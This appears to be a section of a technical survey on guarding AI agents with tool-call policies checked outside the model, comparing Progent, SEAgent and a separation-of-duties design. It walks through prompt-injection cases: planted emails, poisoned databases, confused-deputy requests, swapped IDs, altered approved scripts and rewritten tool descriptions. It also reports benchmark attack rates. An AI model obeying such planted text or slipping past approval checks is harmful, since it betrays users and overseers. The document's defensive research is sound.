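A narrow role mask on the sorting agent should also restrict the agents it recruits, if they run as dynamic users. It might well have blocked the email or the customer records. But the data Costello asked for was in another ticket, and a support agent needs a role such as itil to read any tickets. A role mask can't limit the agent to particular tickets.

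## Research systems that check tool calls outside the model

A rule about a tool's arguments can limit an agent to one ticket, which ServiceNow's role masks cannot do. Several research systems put such rules in a program outside the model. The program checks each tool call against a policy before the call runs and blocks any call the policy does not allow, regardless of what text led the model to make it. OpenSSH's monitor checks requests from its child process in the same way, and Amazon's AgentCore Gateway does this for commercial agents.

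The systems differ in who writes the policy and who can change it while the agent is working. Progent has layers that could separate a vendor's rules from a customer's, though none of the systems was designed for that purpose.

### Rules about arguments

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) defines a policy as a list of rules. Each rule names one tool, allows or forbids it, and can set conditions on its arguments. When Progent blocks a call, it can stop the agent, consult the user, or return an error so that the agent tries something else.

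In their main example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that has arrived by email. The list tells the agent to summarise recent emails and post the summary to the user's own Slack account, which is called "alice". One rule in the policy is:

allow send_slack_msg when to = "alice"

One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks that call, and the agent goes on to post the summary.

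A customer could write a similar rule that lets the support agent update only ticket 4512. Rules that forbid a call take priority over rules that allow it, and Progent blocks any call that matches no rule, in line with the principle of fail-safe defaults.

### A model drafts the policy and a solver checks it

Writing a policy by hand for every request would be impractical, so Progent has a language model draft one from the request and the list of available tools. The model proposes updates as the agent learns more. In one example, the first policy allows only a search for the email with the to-do list. After the agent reads the list, the model proposes adding the tools for reading email and posting to Slack. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model proposes restricting messages to that name.

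Restricting the recipient is safe, but an attacker might also want the model to add a tool. Progent therefore tests every update. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if:

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true, to look for a call that P′ allows and P does not. If the solver finds one, the update needs approval. Android's history suggested the same rule for vendor roles.

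Customers can set Progent to refer additions to a person, reject them all, accept them all, or follow a different rule for each tool. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hand-written policies are prone to error and that hostile text in a tool's result could lead the model to relax the policy. The second warning seems to concern an earlier version of Progent, but it still applies to customers who accept every addition automatically.

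### Results with hand-written and model-written policies

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two benchmarks that plant malicious instructions in the data an agent reads. AgentDojo simulates banking, Slack, travel and office work, while Agent Security Bench (ASB) has ten other scenarios. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded:

| Benchmark | Who wrote the policy | Without Progent | With Progent |
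|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | People allowed harmless read-only tools; a model wrote and updated the rest | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo | As above, but with no updates after the first draft | 39.9% | 2.5% |
| AgentDojo | As in the first row, but a careful person reviewed the draft and every addition | 39.9% | 0% |
| ASB | A model wrote and updated everything | 70.3% | 3.9% |
| ASB | People wrote the rules | 70.3% | 0% |

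The 1.0% and 3.9% figures assume a careless user who approves every addition, so a more cautious setting should lower them. Attackers who knew about Progent and told the model to allow more tools raised their success rate only slightly. Most tests used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, both as the agent and to write policies. The agents still completed about as many ordinary tasks as they did without Progent.

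Shi and colleagues left out two travel attacks that trick the agent into booking a different but legitimate hotel. Progent cannot stop these attacks because the task requires a booking. The results therefore apply to attacks that need a tool call the policy does not allow.

The ASB rules were based on knowledge of which tools to trust. The model lacked that information, and most of its failures involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of real ones. A customer who has already approved a list of tools has this information, and it makes sense to write it into fixed rules instead of relying on the model to identify trusted tools.

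The 0% result for human review assumes a reviewer who never approves an attacker's address or unrestricted use of a sensitive tool. Real reviewers make mistakes, but they would not have to review much, because only 6% of the updates added permissions.

### Whose rule comes first

Progent also supports fixed policies that apply to every task. Organisations, agent developers and users can each have a layer of these policies, and a platform's vendor presumably could too. Progent checks the highest-priority layer first. If a rule there allows or forbids the call, that decision is final. Otherwise, Progent checks the next layer, and it checks the model's policy for the task last.

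Suppose a vendor's layer allows "export tickets" and the customer's layer forbids it. If the vendor's layer ranks higher, Progent allows the export without checking the customer's rule. It blocks the export only if the customer's layer ranks higher.

The procedure that Shi and colleagues describe guarantees only that calls forbidden by a higher layer stay forbidden. If the fixed policy, which is the top layer, has no rule for a call, a lower layer can allow it. Shi and colleagues claim that the combined policies never allow more than the fixed policy does alone, but in their AgentDojo tests the fixed policy allowed only read-only tools, and the model's policy had to allow the others.

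This leaves a gap when the vendor adds tools. Each rule must name its tool, so a customer cannot forbid one that does not exist yet. If the vendor later releases an export tool, the customer's layer will have no rule for it, and the model's policy may allow it. Progent could close the gap by requiring both the customer's layer and the task's policy to allow a call, but the customer would then have to list every tool the agent may use.

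### Labels for tools and agents

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, write rules about kinds of tool instead of individual ones. Their system, SEAgent, uses mandatory access control, in which a central policy applies to everyone and users normally cannot waive it. They define privilege escalation as any action beyond the minimum needed for the user's request, and cover five ways it can happen:

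- A malicious user gives the agent harmful instructions.
- An outsider plants instructions in the data that a tool returns.
- An outsider plants them in a database that the agent searches for background information.
- One agent persuades another, with more access, to act for it as a confused deputy.
- An untrusted agent from a third party misuses a tool itself.

SEAgent handles malicious users by keeping each user's history separate. For the other four, it relies on labels:

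| Labelled item | What the labels record |
|---|---|
| Tool | Whether it acts on something local, external or physical; whether it reads, writes or executes; how sensitive the action is; whether its output is trusted; whether its output is personal |
| Agent | Whether it comes from a verified source |
| Database | Whether its contents are trusted; whether they are personal |

SEAgent records how information flows between agents and their tools. Under one rule, once an agent has received untrusted output from an external tool, SEAgent blocks any call that would write or execute something of moderate or high sensitivity. The person who writes this rule does not need to know the agent's task, but the rule can also block legitimate work. For example, the support agent has to read tickets from outsiders and then update them. If the customer labels the tickets as external and untrusted and the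 update as moderately sensitive, SEAgent will block the update.

A vendor can also change what a customer's rule covers by changing a tool's label. Ji and colleagues recommend that developers or service providers assign the labels, since they know how the tools work, while customers can adapt the rules. If a vendor changed its export tool's label from high to low sensitivity, a customer's rule against sensitive exports would no longer cover that tool. ServiceNow's masks have a similar weakness, because ServiceNow can change what an approved role allows.

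Unlike Progent, SEAgent allows any call that matches no rule. A rule can also make SEAgent prompt the user about a suspicious call, and the user can choose to always allow that pattern. This creates a permanent exception that overrides the original rule, which fits poorly with a mandatory policy. In the tests, every rule blocked calls outright, so users never had this choice.

No attack succeeded against SEAgent on the AgentDojo benchmark, while 39.14% succeeded against an unprotected agent. None succeeded on an extended version of InjecAgent either, where poisoned databases caused the unprotected agent to take physically harmful actions in 80% of cases. These results depend on correct labels, which a language model assigned and people then checked.

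Ji and colleagues measured how often SEAgent wrongly blocked tasks on a different benchmark, API-Bank. It blocked none of the tasks that needed one or two tools and two (5.13%) of those that needed more. In both blocked tasks, the agent had consulted Wikipedia before taking a sensitive action, such as recording health data. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, but anyone can edit it, so this would give attackers a place to plant instructions.

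The evidence for SEAgent is more limited in systems with several agents. The SEAgent paper describes one case of the confused deputy attack, in which a malicious search agent asks a smart-lock agent to open the front door. The test of how well groups of agents complete ordinary tasks was run with the labels and rules turned off, so it does not show how often SEAgent would block legitimate cooperation between agents.

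### Approval for the exact bytes

Approving an action provides little protection if the agent can change what runs afterwards. Suppose an administrator approves a script that archives closed tickets, and the agent then replaces the contents of the file with commands that delete them. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, a preprint by a single independent researcher, presents a design that prevents this. It has four parts:

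| Part | Task |
|---|---|
| Planner | Drafts an action |
| Policy gate | Allows it, refuses it or asks a person |
| Executor | Runs the action after checking the approval |
| Auditor | Reviews the log of decisions and actions |

The gate computes a digest, a short fingerprint of the file's exact bytes, and records it with the approval. The executor computes the digest again before running the file. If even one character has changed, the digests differ and the file does not run. The agent can use each approval only once.

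Jing added both features after the early versions failed. The first version checked only the description of the action, and in two of seven tests the agent's altered file ran and deleted a decoy. After the fix, the altered file didn't run in any of the seven tests. Checking the file's bytes raised the share blocked from 61.3% to 90.3% across the benchmark's 31 cases of altered actions and misused approvals.

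The full benchmark has 313 cases, including normal work, openly dangerous commands and simulated faults. The headline figures for attack success come from 117 attempts to disguise a dangerous command:

| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No checks | 98.3% |
| A gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% |
| The full design, without a sandbox | 30.8% |
| The full design, with an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% |

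The sandbox accounts for the last reduction, from 30.8% to 7.7%. Some disguised commands passed the gate, but the operating system still blocked them from writing outside the permitted folder.

The 7.7% comes from a model of how the sandbox behaves. When Jing ran some of the attacks against the real sandbox, 5 of the 66 (7.6%) that properly tested it took effect. The rates are close, but the model had predicted that a different five attacks would succeed, so it is a poor guide to which attacks the sandbox stops. One of the attacks that took effect deleted a file on another disk volume, which the sandbox should have prevented.

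The design also refused 6 of 54 normal tasks, or 11.1%. With so few tasks, the true rate could plausibly be from 5% to 22%. In all six cases, the gate allowed the task and the sandbox refused it, because their lists of permitted folders did not match. Better configuration could prevent many of these refusals.

Jing also gave three models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, written instructions to seek approval before dangerous actions. In a smaller sample, they let through between 89.8% and 100% of disguised commands. However, this count assumes that the agent approves its own requests, so a model that asked for approval, as instructed, still counted as letting the command through. The results for the four-part design rest on the same assumption, so both approaches might do better with an attentive person answering the requests.

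The three systems give different people control over the policy:

| | Progent | SEAgent | Jing's design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the policy? | A model for each task; people for the fixed layers | The designers supply basic rules, which customers can adapt | The designer, in one file of 17 rules |
| Who can change it during a task? | The model can narrow it; additions need approval | The user can add exceptions where a rule allows it | The agent cannot; a person can override a refusal |
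| Can it keep vendor and customer rules apart? | Yes, in separate layers | Not by design; all the rules are in one database | Not by design; all the rules are in one file |

### The missing policy author

Christodorescu and colleagues' contrast between agents and Android apps suggests an objection to any such policy: an agent has no developer who could write it in advance. The agent's task is unknown until a user types it, often vaguely. A model can infer a policy from the request, but once the agent has read outside material, hostile text may mislead that model too. Clearing the agent's context before each new task would prevent this, but the agent would lose information it might need.

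Progent addresses part of this objection. It has a model write the first policy before the agent reads any outside data, and in the AgentDojo tests that policy alone cut the attack success rate to 2.5%. Christodorescu and colleagues called for policy languages that can show how a new policy changes an agent's privileges, and Progent's solver does this. The solver can detect that an update adds a permission, but somebody still has to judge whether the task needs it.

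*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) proposes setting a role beforehand as an upper limit on what an agent can do, then giving the agent only the tools for its current step within that limit. An agent with a DataReader role, for example, could never write data or send messages, even if its plan included such a step. An agent that has to calculate a cost and then email the result could not use the email tool during the calculation.

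This design needs an administrator to choose the role. Del Rosario and colleagues have the planner assign it, but the planner is usually a language model, which might choose too broad a role for a vague request. The narrowing can also fail when a developer doesn't list the tools for a task. In CrewAI, a framework for building agents, the agent then gets all its tools.

Restricting which tools an agent can call does not protect the arguments it passes to them. Ji and colleagues demonstrated this against CaMeL, a research system that fixes the sequence of tool calls before the agent reads outside data. A homeowner asked the agent to let their daughter in, using an ID from a recent message. An attacker had added text to the message that substituted another ID. The agent called the right tools in the right order but gave the attacker access to the house. Progent could have prevented this if the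 policy had listed the daughter's ID, but the message was the only source for that ID.

The objection is strongest against policies that try to fit one task exactly. A customer can write a useful limit without knowing the task. For example, the company that runs the support agent knows that the agent should never export the whole queue, whatever a user asks. A person can write that limit once, and a model can draft narrower rules for each request. If the model's rules allow too much, the agent still cannot export the whole queue.

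### Tools that change after approval

A policy can also become outdated when a vendor changes a tool. With MCP, the vendor of a tool server supplies the tools' descriptions and may also run the tools' code. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that these descriptions are outside instructions, because an agent reads them to learn how to use the tools. A vendor can therefore change what an agent does by rewriting a description, without changing the agent's permissions.

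The designers of Progent and SEAgent did not test such changes, but their descriptions suggest what would happen:

| Vendor's change | Progent | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a tool | Blocks it during a task unless the policy allows it; the model may include it in the next task's policy | Allows it unless its labels match a blocking rule |
| Rewrites a description | May mislead the model that drafts the policy | Keeps the tool's old labels |
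| Changes what a tool does, under the same name | Allows the same calls as before | Keeps the tool's old labels |

Progent trusts the list of tools when it drafts a policy, so a vendor could influence the policy through a tool's description. If a vendor rewrote an export tool's description to claim that every ticket update requires the tool, the model might include it in the first policy. Progent accepts that policy without approval unless the customer requires a review. SEAgent assumes that all tools come from a trusted source, and Jing does not consider attacks through suppliers.

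Web browsers partly solve the same problem with a protection called Subresource Integrity. A website's developer can record a fingerprint of a script supplied by another company, and the browser will refuse to run the script if it has changed. Christodorescu and colleagues describe this protection and note that agents lack comparable ways to check where their instructions come from. The defences they survey include one that signs and vets tool manifests, the files that describe each tool.

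A signature can show who published a description and that nobody else has altered it. The vendor can still sign a new version, so the customer also needs a record of the version it approved. The agent's platform could store a digest of each tool's name, description and parameters, as Jing's gate does for files, and block any tool whose digest changes. If the vendor added a "forward to" field to the support agent's update tool, the platform would withhold the new version until an administrator had reviewed it.

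A digest of the description does not cover code on the vendor's server. The vendor could make the update tool also email each ticket to another company without changing the tool's name, description or parameters. A customer that runs the server itself can keep the approved version of the code. Otherwise, the customer can only limit what the server can reach, as a narrower database role would have done in the Supabase demonstration.
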